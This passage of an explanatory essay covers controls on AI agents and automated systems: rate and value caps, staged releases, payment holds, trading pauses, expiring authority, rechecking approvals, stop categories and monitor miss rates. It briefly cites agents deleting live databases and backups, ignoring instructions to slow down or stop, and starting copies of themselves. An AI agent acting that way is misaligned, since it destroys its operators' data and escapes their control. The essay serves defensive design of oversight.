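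The cap of 10,000 deletions isn't enough by itself. At 50 deletions a second, the agent would reach it in 200 seconds, before the staff could stop it, so every serious fault would result in all 10,000 deletions. A cap of 600 without a rate limit would keep the loss small, but the agent would reach it every 12 seconds. A legitimate job to clear the table would need 49 renewals, and whoever had to approve them would probably stop reading the requests.

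If a cap of 10,000 deletions resets every hour, an agent deleting 7,200 records an hour will never reach it. The cap should therefore reset only after someone has checked the agent's work.

### Rate and value caps

An agent told to work slowly may ignore the instruction, so a separate program should enforce the limit and hold the password needed to act. The agent sends its request to this program, which checks the size of the action, the amount already done in the current period and the running total. The program then carries out, delays or refuses the request.

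The number of payments is a poor measure of the money at risk, because one transfer can be worth more than a thousand others. A cap on each payment helps, but an agent can stay under a €10,000 cap and still lose €990,000 in 100 payments of €9,900. The program therefore also has to limit the total value of payments per hour or day.

A limit that rises with activity can fail when it is most needed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion of market value (CNN Money, 2010).

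During the crash, one investor's program was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This limited its speed only relative to the market's trading volume. If panic multiplied that volume by ten, the program would sell ten times as fast, and its own sales would add to the volume used to calculate the next minute's limit.

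The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. That is roughly 2,700 a minute, compared with about 190 a minute if all 75,000 had been spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The program wasn't the only source of selling pressure, since all the investors selling to reduce their holdings sold a net 80,000 contracts in those minutes. But a fixed limit, or a rule to stop at a certain price, would have removed a large part of the selling pressure.

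Later that year, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which it first enforced against Knight Capital. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. Each broker sets its own thresholds, which must be reasonable. Knight's account limit did not block any orders, which shows why the rule requires controls that reject them.

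Exchanges run similar checks. Two weeks after the crash, the chairman of the CME Group, which operates the market where E-minis trade, told the Senate that the company was about to make credit checks before each trade mandatory (Duffy (2010), in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). It also rejected orders priced far from the current market, which can result from typing errors.

### Staged release and Google's unstaged data

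In a staged release, a company sends a change to a small share of its machines, waits, compares them with the rest and then widens the release. Each wait must be long enough for a fault to appear and for staff to halt the release. CrowdStrike needed 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update. If the company had sent the update to 1% of computers first and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, assuming the first group was typical.

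Google Cloud's staged release process failed to catch the fault behind its outage on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, an affected customer, reposted Google's full account of the outage on a status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). A Google program called Service Control checks whether each request to the company's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, Google began adding a new kind of quota check to it, one region at a time. The faulty part of the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout, so the staged release never tested that part.

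At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed everywhere when it read the blank fields.

Google's engineers were working on the incident within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. They had already built a "red button" to switch off the new check, but it wasn't ready to use until about 25 minutes into the incident, and they didn't finish applying it until 40 minutes in. The change that caused the incident had reached every region before anyone could have read an alert. If it had reached one region an hour, the engineers would have had time to protect the others.

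The outage continued in the largest regions after the check was switched off, because so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Recovery can therefore need its own rate limit.

Google also admitted that it had not put the new feature behind a flag, a setting that would have let it switch the feature on gradually. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that with a flag, "the issue would have been caught in staging". This seems right only if one of the early test projects had received a policy with blank fields. Google's other promise, to spread data gradually even when the business wants it everywhere at once, addresses the failure more directly.

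Staging is risky when the change is itself a defence, because attackers can exploit the unrepaired flaw while the company waits. Ghanem would let software on its own install an AI-written security repair if the repair has passed fixed tests, goes to a small group of machines first and reverses automatically when something breaks.

### Delaying the moment an action becomes final

A company can also let its agent act at full speed but delay when its actions become final. With a payment hold, the bank or the company's own software keeps the agent's payment instruction pending, and anyone with the right access can cancel it until the hold ends.

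In the first section's example, a payment became final after 30 seconds, but the staff could cancel it only after 95. A ten-minute hold would leave them more than eight minutes to spare without making anyone work faster. The company could limit the inconvenience by paying established suppliers at once and holding only large payments or payments to new accounts.

Deletion can work the same way. The database marks a record as deleted and hides it, and a separate process permanently removes it days later. Until then, removing the mark restores the record.

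A hold also changes the rate formula. If actions can be reversed for a time *H* and the total delay is *D*, a stop that also cancels everything still on hold leaves only the actions older than *H*. The highest safe rate becomes

tolerable loss / (*D* − *H*)

as long as *H* is shorter than *D*. With the 300-second delay, a hold of 288 seconds would let the agent keep deleting 50 records a second and still lose only 600. With a hold longer than 300 seconds it would lose none. A recycle bin that keeps records for a week is therefore usually a better protection than making an agent work 25 times more slowly.

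In 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database. Ghanem writes that the company recovered the data from a snapshot the platform had kept, although the agent could not have reversed the deletion. Replit then began automatically separating test data from live data, improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

A hold doesn't protect against an agent that can end it early or delete the retained copies, as happened with PocketOS's backups. It also works only if someone is warned in time, because a bad payment that nobody notices becomes final when the hold expires. Some deletions should be permanent, though. If a customer has a legal right to have their data erased, keeping it for another month may breach that right.

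### Five seconds in the flash crash

The other way to gain time is to let the system run normally and pause it automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. During the flash crash, CME's system paused trading for five seconds.

Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When few buyers are present, one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's software checked for these chains. If the stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half of one percent, the software stopped matching buyers with sellers. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, except orders to trade at any price.

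At 2:45:27 p.m. New York time, the E-mini stood just under 1,070. Within about a second, selling and a chain of stop orders took it to 1,056. More stop orders were about to trigger when the software paused trading. According to Duffy, the market reopened five seconds later at 1,056.75 and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

Duffy had an interest in praising his own exchange's software, but the regulators' report, as quoted by Drum (2010), also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. The price had been falling within fractions of a second and began to rise as soon as trading resumed. This is fairly good evidence that the pause helped, although we can't know what would have happened without it.

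A person can't diagnose much in five seconds. The pause probably worked because it gave buyers, many of them running programs, time to place orders. The large seller's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., as the market rose. An official advisory committee thought that five seconds had worked well but might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A paused AI agent has no buyers to correct its mistake, so the pause will change nothing unless a person or another program checks the agent before it resumes.

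The pause also covered only one market. Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to rise. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of them, but Duffy believed orders then went to other exchanges without comparable protection. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered, because at that time of day they required a 20% fall and the Dow fell just under 10%.

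### How limit up-limit down works

American exchanges now share a system called limit up-limit down, which the SEC first approved as a trial in 2012. It applies to a stock on every exchange at once, so traders can't avoid a pause by sending their orders elsewhere.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how the system sets a band around a share's average trading price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. Smaller companies' shares usually get 10%, and very cheap ones get more. When the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the highest bid rises to the upper one, the share enters a "limit state" of up to 15 seconds. Unless traders fill or cancel the order in that time, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

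Moise (2023) explains that the 15-second limit state is meant to deal with a momentary shortage of buyers or sellers, while the five-minute pause allows for a real change in what the share is worth. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about eight in nine limit states ended without a pause. A company that gets too many alerts from its AI agents could similarly hold an unusual action for a few seconds while automatic checks run, and call a person only if the checks don't resolve it.

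The threshold also needs a sensible baseline. Many early pauses occurred because of how the system chose the day's first reference price for shares that hadn't traded in the opening auction. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75% after a correction.

### Do trading pauses calm markets?

Researchers disagree about how trading pauses affect markets. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq data to study the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. Traders learned more about the right price during a pause, but afterwards prices were more volatile and trading was harder. In *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, Kasahara and Yamada found that pauses in Tokyo reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices.

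Hautsch and Horvath compared episodes under the new rules with similar price movements from before the rules existed, so other changes in the market could have affected the result. Kasahara and Yamada used the fact that Tokyo sets its thresholds in yen, which makes trading in some shares more likely to pause for reasons unrelated to their volatility. Their design seems stronger for judging a single pause, but it can't show what would happen if Tokyo had no pauses at all.

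European results fall between the two. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, examined 10,000 financial instruments and found lower volatility after a trading pause but a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Markets often calm down after a sharp move anyway, so the pause may not have caused the fall in volatility.

SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang studied an outcome closer to the original purpose of preventing prices from plunging and then bouncing back. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, they found fewer large reversals under limit up-limit down than when individual shares had no limits. It also did better than the simpler pauses it replaced under some of their methods, but not others.

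As a limit approaches, traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it, which brings it on. Economists call this the magnet effect. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) lists studies that found the effect, others that found the reverse and others that found it only for rising prices. People who supervise AI agents could cause something similar by rushing their most urgent jobs through before reaching a daily cap.

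### When waiting causes the harm

Slowing down is a poor defence against an intruder who is copying files. For such cases, Ghanem relies on the advance limits described in the previous section. He calls a class of actions authorised under these limits an action envelope, and requires that the organisation can undo each action within a time it can tolerate.

An envelope divides the work between an accountable owner and a supervisor. The owner decides which actions the envelope may contain and accepts the remaining risk. The supervisor adjusts the limits within the owner's policy, watches the system, can halt it, and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. The organisation records who approved each change to the limits.

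Suppose a company lets its security software disconnect office computers for 30 minutes at a time unless a person extends the disconnection. The staff need ten minutes to respond. An intruder who moves to a new computer every 27 seconds, the fastest pace in the CrowdStrike case cited earlier, could reach about 22 computers in that time. If the software were limited to ten disconnections, it would reach that limit after four and a half minutes.

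But an attacker could fake the signs of an intrusion to make the software disconnect healthy computers. If the company can work with up to 30 computers offline, it can set the limit anywhere from 22 to 30. If it can work with at most 15 offline, no limit protects it from both real and faked intrusions, and it needs staff who respond faster or a milder action, such as slowing the computers' connections.

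Ghanem predicts that checking a sample of actions taken within well-chosen limits will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action when there are many. This fits what researchers know about complacency, but nobody has tested it directly.

### A minimum time for lethal decisions

Some writers want the law to guarantee people a minimum time to decide. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an American policy proposal, would require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

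ARI bases the figure partly on driving research. Drivers who take over from an automated car with less than about three seconds' notice can't form even a basic picture of the traffic, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds. At the upper end, combat studies found that delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from enemy. Commanders could waive the minimum when operations required it. The minimum would not apply to defences against incoming rockets or shells, because some of these defences must react in milliseconds.

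The driving figures are as weak a guide here as for AI agents, because an officer has to judge whether a label on a screen is correct. ARI also cites the Tornado shot down in 2003 and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. That is hard to reconcile with FlightGlobal's report of a launch from 25 kilometres away, since the missile would have needed to average more than 2.5 kilometres a second. Even if ARI's figure is right, nearly ten seconds wasn't enough, and ARI accepts that a five-second minimum might not have saved the aircraft.

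The main objection to the minimum is that it would put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia used systems that attack at machine speed. ARI concedes this but replies that the exceptions cover the most urgent defences, that American systems already work with communication delays, and that even fast air-defence systems leave supervisors a few seconds.

A five-second wait does little harm when there is a single attack that isn't urgent. The objection to waiting is stronger when there are many attacks to consider. If 100 recommendations arrive together and one officer considers each for five seconds, the last waits more than eight minutes. If all 100 timers run at once, the wait meets the rule after five seconds, but the officer has had an average of only a twentieth of a second for each recommendation. A minimum decision time therefore protects human judgement only if there is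 also a limit on how many decisions one person handles, in this case twelve a minute. An enemy could exploit that limit by sending a swarm of cheap drones, and it is unclear whether a drone that explodes on impact would count as an incoming munition, which is exempt, or as a platform, which isn't.

Waivers ease the problem for commanders but weaken the rule. Commanders would request waivers mostly under pressure, when people are also most likely to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it.

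### Harm that a rate bound doesn't contain

The rate formula works only if harm comes in small pieces. If a company can tolerate losing €100,000 and its agent can send €2 million in one transfer, even a limit of one transfer a year is too high. A cap on the size of each payment solves that. Other actions are harder to measure, because a single short command can delete a whole database. A limit on commands per minute would not have helped PocketOS, but a limit on records deleted per minute might have. The program enforcing the limit therefore has to measure each action's effects, and where it can't, the company needs a hold or approval before the action runs.

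Several agents can each stay within a limit while their combined total exceeds it. Fifty agents deleting 2 records a second each would delete 100 a second and empty the table in five minutes, exactly when the stop takes effect. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a company may start more agents when each one is slow, and some agents can start copies of themselves.

Harm can also continue after the agent stops. If an agent publishes a password, thieves can use it for weeks. If it releases a program that doubles the number of infected machines every minute, one infected machine becomes 32 in five minutes, and stopping the agent doesn't stop the infection. A rate limit meant to keep losses tolerable therefore has to be set by counting all the later harm from each action. If that harm has no clear limit, a rate limit can't reliably cap the total loss unless it blocks the action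 entirely.

### What an aggregate cap would need

The simplest way to limit many agents together is to place the cap on the system they could damage. If a database accepts no more than 2 deletions a second from all users combined, the limit holds however many agents there are. Limit up-limit down works like this, because its price bands apply to a share regardless of who is trading it.

When the thing at risk is spread over several systems, such as a company's money in four banks, the agents' requests have to pass through programs that keep a shared count. The market access rule similarly requires a broker's credit thresholds to cover a customer's orders in aggregate, so the customer can't raise the limit by sending orders to five exchanges. But a customer who uses five brokers may still get a separate limit from each, since no broker sees the others' orders.

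A shared count has to meet several conditions:

- It must attach to the owner or the account, so that starting a new agent doesn't create a new allowance.
- The program must reserve part of the allowance before an action begins. Otherwise two agents can both see €1,000 left and both spend it.
- Pending actions must count as well as finished ones, or an agent could schedule a month's payments in a minute.
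- Each agent needs a maximum share, because otherwise one faulty agent could use up the allowance and block the others' legitimate work.

A shared count can also make every agent that depends on it fail at once. Google's Service Control, a system for enforcing quotas, failed worldwide partly because quotas have to be consistent worldwide. Updates to the remaining allowance do have to spread within seconds, but changes to the rules, such as the policy with the blank fields, can usually go to one region first. Each agent also needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach the count.

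## What should the system do when no human decision arrives?

Suppose the payment agent has prepared a €3,000 transfer that needs a clerk's approval, and the clerk has gone home. The program that holds the bank password can fail closed, keeping the money until somebody approves, or fail open, sending it after, say, ten minutes without an answer. The same choice arises when the program can't reach an automatic check, such as the shared total of what the company's agents have spent.

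For a payment that can wait, failing closed is usually right, because an attacker with a stack of forged invoices could otherwise disable the check and have them all paid. Failing open can look cheaper if we assume that the check is missing only by chance. For example, if a late payment costs €40 and one in 10,000 unchecked payments goes wrong and loses €5,000, sending a payment unchecked costs 50 cents on average, an eightieth of the cost of paying late. But failing closed also has a weakness, since anyone who can disable the check can stop the company from paying its bills.

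One system can use both rules for different checks. After its June 2025 outage, Google said it would redesign Service Control so that customers' requests would still go through when a check failed. That is sensible for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds one does little damage, but it would be reckless for the check on whether the customer is authorised.

*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a separate program that scores each action before an AI system takes it. If the score is too uncertain, or if people have audited too few similar cases, the system blocks the action and sends it for review. In the paper's example, a clinician asks an AI assistant to draft a reply to a patient who has a possible side effect and wants to know whether to keep taking a medicine. The system holds the draft, but the patient still has to decide about the next dose, so the hospital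 also needs a standard reply that tells the patient whom to phone.

### Authority that expires

An agent working within an action envelope doesn't ask before each action, so a missing answer can't stop it. But its authority can expire unless someone renews it. On many trains, the brakes come on if the driver doesn't respond to a device at intervals. Similarly, the program that holds a software agent's password can stop accepting requests at a set time unless someone extends it.

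Suppose the supervisor loses their connection just after renewing the agent's authority. The agent can start new actions until the renewal period, *L*, runs out. An action that starts at the last moment may continue for a further time, *C*. So the longest the agent can act without supervision is

*L* + *C*

In the record-deletion example, each deletion is immediate, so *C* is close to zero. At 2 deletions a second, a five-minute renewal period limits the loss after the last renewal to 600 records, the amount the company can tolerate. Unlike the limit in the previous section, this one holds even if nobody responds to a warning. The price is a lot of renewals:

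| Renewal period | Renewals in eight hours | Most records deleted after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 600 |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 3,600 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 14,400 |

Work already under way can matter more than the renewal period. If the payment agent's authority expires at 6 p.m., the bank will still send the 200 payments already scheduled for midnight. To prevent this, something has to check the agent's authority again when each payment runs.

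Renewal also has to involve a real decision. If a program renews the agent's authority every five minutes, the renewals show only that the program is running. Expiry alone might not have ended the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI's staff didn't yet know they had a reason to withhold renewal.

Perez discusses proposals for the processors that run AI models to stop working unless their licence is periodically renewed. This reverses the usual default, in which a system keeps running until someone stops it, but he notes that its value depends on who decides whether to renew the licence and on what evidence. A fault in the licensing service could also shut down every processor that relied on it.

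### Why an approval needs checking again

An approval can become invalid before it expires. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a $4,800 claim, but before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The original approval was correct when given, but it no longer justifies the payment because the claim now needs senior review.

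*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves a general version of this problem. Suppose an agent asks to write to a file. The system checks that the file is unlocked and approves the write. Another agent then locks the file, but the first agent's write goes ahead because the system has already recorded its approval. Better rules wouldn't help, because the approval was correct when the system gave it.

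A second check just before the write shortens the gap between check and write. To eliminate the gap, the system has to check and act in one indivisible step, which Fernandez calls an atomic decision boundary. A database can do this by locking the relevant records before the check and unlocking them after the action.

The proof applies when something outside the system's control can change the relevant facts between the check and the action. It shows that a bad action is possible, not that one is likely. Suppose changes that should block a payment arrive at random, once an hour on average. A two-hour-old approval then has an 86% chance of being out of date. If the program checks again 50 milliseconds before paying, the chance of a change in that gap is about one in 72,000. At 1,000 payments a day, that is about one bad payment every ten weeks. Many companies could accept that risk, but an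 attacker might time a change to fall in the gap.

Fernandez shows that even when a person approves an action, the system still has to check the situation when the action runs, because it may change while the person is thinking or after they click. A clerk who approves a payment at 9 a.m. is judging the account as it stood then, so if the payment runs at noon, the program has to check the account at noon.

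Fernandez classifies several widely used permission systems, including Amazon's, as having a gap and his own protocol as having none, but he is assessing his own work. In practice, a company can lock its own ledger, but it can only shorten the gap for facts it doesn't control, such as a supplier's bank details or a pedestrian's movements.

Bhadane and colleagues tested rechecking on 42 scripted cases, 27 containing a failure and 15 clean. Their controller records the facts behind each approval and cancels the permission to act if any of those facts changes. They compared it with a system that approves an action once and never looks again:

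| Result | Approves once | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated approvals found, of 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Harmful effects from 23 actions that should not have gone ahead | 15 | 1 |
| Actions sent to a person, of 43 | 5 | 14 |
| Clean cases held needlessly, of 15 | 0 | 1 |

The controller held 14 of the 15 affected actions. The remaining action was still valid when the controller released it, but the facts changed before it finished, so the system had to compensate for its effect afterwards.

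This is a weak test of how well the controller would work in practice. Bhadane and colleagues wrote the rules and the cases, used no live agent, and chose a comparison system that couldn't recheck. They acknowledge that an ordinary rule check at the moment of payment could catch many of the same changes. Two of the four authors have e-mail addresses at runctrl.ai, which suggests a commercial interest in the approach.

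People had to handle 14 actions instead of 5, which is a useful warning even if the exact figures wouldn't carry over. If nobody is on duty and the system fails closed, all 14 have to wait. This number depends partly on which facts the system watches. In five further cases with many irrelevant changes, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five permissions needlessly, while one that watched only the relevant facts made no new decisions. But if the designers leave out a fact that matters, an outdated approval will get through.

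### When switching off is dangerous

Blocking a payment leaves the money where it was, but some machines become dangerous when they stop. An electromagnetic crane drops its load if someone cuts the power.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three ways of stopping. The last column of the table applies them to software agents, which the standard doesn't cover.

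| Stop category | What the machine does | Equivalent for a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power to its moving parts at once | End the program and revoke its passwords immediately |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then loses power | Finish or reverse the current step, then revoke the passwords |
| 2 | Slows down under control and keeps its power | Pause with the passwords still valid |

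An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the hazard. On a heavy saw, a category 0 stop cuts the power and lets the blade coast, while a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it sooner.

An agent moving customer records between two databases has a similar problem. If somebody ends it mid-step, some customers may appear in both databases and others in neither. A category 1 stop avoids this but takes longer, and an agent that is ignoring instructions may also ignore the instruction to stop. A separate program should therefore set a deadline of, say, 20 seconds and then revoke the agent's passwords, whether or not it has finished. The company has to include those 20 seconds in its stopping time. A category 2 stop suits a routine pause, but it leaves the agent's access in place, so a misbehaving agent could start again.

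The parts of a process plant have to stop in the right order. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and notes that stopping abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. For example, if two chemicals are reacting in a vessel and giving off heat, a safe shutdown first cuts off the supply of chemicals but keeps the cooling water and the stirrer running while the remaining chemicals react. If the pressure rises too far, the plant vents gas to equipment that burns or absorbs it. The cooling stops last. Turning everything off at once would leave the reaction running without cooling.

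Plant designers have to make the sequence work when the power fails, too. They often fit valves with springs that close the fuel line and open the cooling line when power is lost. Springs aren't enough where cooling needs pumps. The operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically after the earthquake of March 2011, but their fuel kept producing heat. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

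The payment agent also needs to be shut down in a set order. When its authority expires, a separate program should block new payments, cancel the midnight batch, save the records and only then end the agent. If the program revoked the bank login first, it might have no way of cancelling the batch. The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to stop in "a safe state", but Perez found that neither the Act nor any other instrument he surveyed defines that state or the order of steps for reaching it.

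### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

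That November, Cruise explained the cause in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to respond to those by moving the car out of traffic. That makes sense after a minor sideswipe, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and the new software keeps the car still after a collision like this one.

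The car pulled over without a human command and without waiting for anyone to check whether moving was safe. This fallback was meant to reduce danger, but whether it did depended on what the car had hit, which the software had got wrong. Designers should therefore consider how much information a fallback requires. Staying still after an unclear collision requires much less than finding a clear path to the kerb.

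Staying still can also be wrong, for instance on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. A car can have a different fallback for each situation, but every extra one adds another way for the software to select the wrong fallback.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, provides a more systematic way to choose when to fall back. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a much simpler one, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup controller while that controller can still bring the system to safety.

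The monitor needs to know the recoverable region, *R*, which is the set of situations from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. If *x* is the current situation and *T* is the time until the next check, the complex controller may continue only if

Reach(*x*, *T*) ⊆ *R*

Here Reach(*x*, *T*) means every situation the system could get into before the next check, and ⊆ means that all of them lie inside *R*. If any lies outside, the monitor must switch now. If it waited until the system reached the edge of *R*, the system might cross the edge between two checks.

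Suppose a driverless truck approaches a wall at its top speed of 10 metres a second. The simple controller does nothing but brake, losing 5 metres a second of speed every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks five times a second, and the truck covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to start braking if fewer than 12 metres remain. (A real truck would also need a margin for wet roads and slow brakes.)

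Now suppose the monitor should have switched at 12 metres but detects the wall half a second late, when only 7 metres remain. The simple controller brakes exactly as its designers proved it would, but the truck still hits the wall at about 5.5 metres a second. The proof covers only situations inside *R*, and the truck had already left *R* when it began to brake. Braking late still reduces the damage.

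The same test can work for software. Suppose an agent is rebuilding a shop's database overnight, the shop opens at 6 a.m., and restoring the old copy takes two hours. If a monitor checks every 15 minutes, it can let the agent continue at 3:45 but not at 4:00, because the next check, at 4:15, would leave too little time to restore the copy. The simple controller here is a short restore script, which staff can rehearse.

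Simplex needs a simple action that is safe for long enough and a reliable way to calculate when that action will stop working. A warehouse truck has both, but an agent negotiating with customers by e-mail has neither, because no calculation shows which promises the company can still withdraw. Bad information can also defeat the method. If a monitor's sensors wrongly report a clear road, the recoverable region it calculates may be wrong even when the calculation itself has no errors.

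### How often monitors miss a problem

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a system that checks each action by a robot-controlling AI agent before it starts and monitors it while it runs. In a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base, the advance checks blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. But a permitted action can become dangerous while it runs, such as when someone walks into the workspace or the arm pushes too hard. The monitoring missed 38.7% of these later violations and caught only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close.

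Those figures are weak evidence of how well a real monitor would perform, because Qin and colleagues set the chance of detection themselves instead of measuring how often sensors recognise danger. They chose values between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment, with an average of 0.6. The monitor then detected 61.3% of violations, close to that average.

The 24.8% rate is low because the monitor was designed to watch for people only in the environment set up for sharing with them, which made up a quarter of the trials. If it detected nine in ten people there and none elsewhere, the overall rate would be about 22.5%. The figure therefore shows what happens if someone walks into an area the designers assumed would be empty, not that a robot working among people would miss three out of four of them.

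The study is more useful for showing how the detection rate affects outcomes. When Qin and colleagues raised the monitor's sensitivity from zero to its maximum, the share of violations in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 79.6% to zero. They say that greater sensitivity causes more false alarms, but they give no false-alarm rate for these runs, so we can't tell from the results which setting is best. Even after the monitor detected a problem, returning the robot to an earlier state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions had nothing to reverse.

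A monitor usually gets more than one chance. If it catches a problem with probability *s* at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of catching it within *k* checks is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* at 0.6, three checks catch 93.6% of cases. But each check takes time, so the monitor has to start braking at 16 metres instead of 12 to give the truck three chances to detect the wall. And if mud covers the camera, all three checks will probably fail together.

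### Keeping essential services running without AI

After a hospital or water company safely stops an AI system, it must still treat patients or supply water. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops. The minimum would be enough to assess which patients need urgent care, authorise payments or keep water flowing, and each sector would have its own rules. The authority that can order a shutdown would also need a plan for working without the systems it had stopped.

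Perez's case rests on the assumption that some stops will fail or cause harm themselves. An authority that knows a shutdown will close every emergency department has a strong reason to delay it. If the hospitals can manage for a few days without the AI, the authority can act earlier and on weaker evidence. American continuity rules for health care, banking and electricity require emergency plans, but according to Perez none requires an organisation to be able to provide its service without AI. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act mentions moving work to a backup system or an earlier version, which could just be an older AI model.

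Suppose an AI system helps a hospital pharmacy process 600 prescriptions a day, and staff can process 150 by hand. If 120 of the 600 are urgent, staff can still process those when the system stops. But after a three-day stoppage, 1,350 prescriptions are waiting. If the restored system handles 700 a day while 600 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog takes almost two weeks. A fallback plan should therefore say which work staff will drop as well as which they will do first.

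The main objection is cost. The hospital has to keep enough people who can do the work by hand, although it probably bought the AI to need fewer of them. Those people also have to practise, since skills can decline when people rely on AI. One option is to process some prescriptions by hand every week, which is less efficient but tests the fallback regularly. Paper forms and local copies of patients' records also matter, because a network failure could stop even staff who can work without the AI.

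For machines, Perez recommends a clearly marked manual control that anyone nearby can use to trigger a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. This would help with an overheating oven, but it can't stop an agent that is emptying a bank account.

### False stops and disabled safeguards

A system that falls back whenever it is unsure will often do so unnecessarily. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 1% of the payment agent's good payments, or about ten a day out of 1,000. If the agent makes one mistake every ten days and the monitor catches 60% of these mistakes, staff will deal with about 170 false stops for each mistake it catches. They will be tempted to approve everything or turn the monitor off.

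In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had been concerned about false alarms, so its software delayed hard braking for one second after it identified an emergency. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

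Uber's concern was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash behind it. But Uber was wrong to weaken the automatic response and rely on a person who had too little time to react and was probably not watching.

False stops are easier to tolerate if each one disrupts less. A payment monitor could hold just the suspicious transfer, and halt the whole agent only if several look wrong. Similarly, a robot can slow down when it isn't sure whether a person is nearby. This won't work for every system, because some, such as a rocket's self-destruct system, have no partial response.

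Staff sometimes have good reasons to switch a safeguard off, such as repairing a faulty sensor. But they may forget to switch it back on, or leave it off because work goes more smoothly without it. Expiring authority can help here too. If a technician disables the payment monitor at 2 a.m. for a four-hour repair, it should come back on at 6 a.m. unless a named person extends the shutdown. If the monitor still isn't working by then, the agent should stop sending payments.
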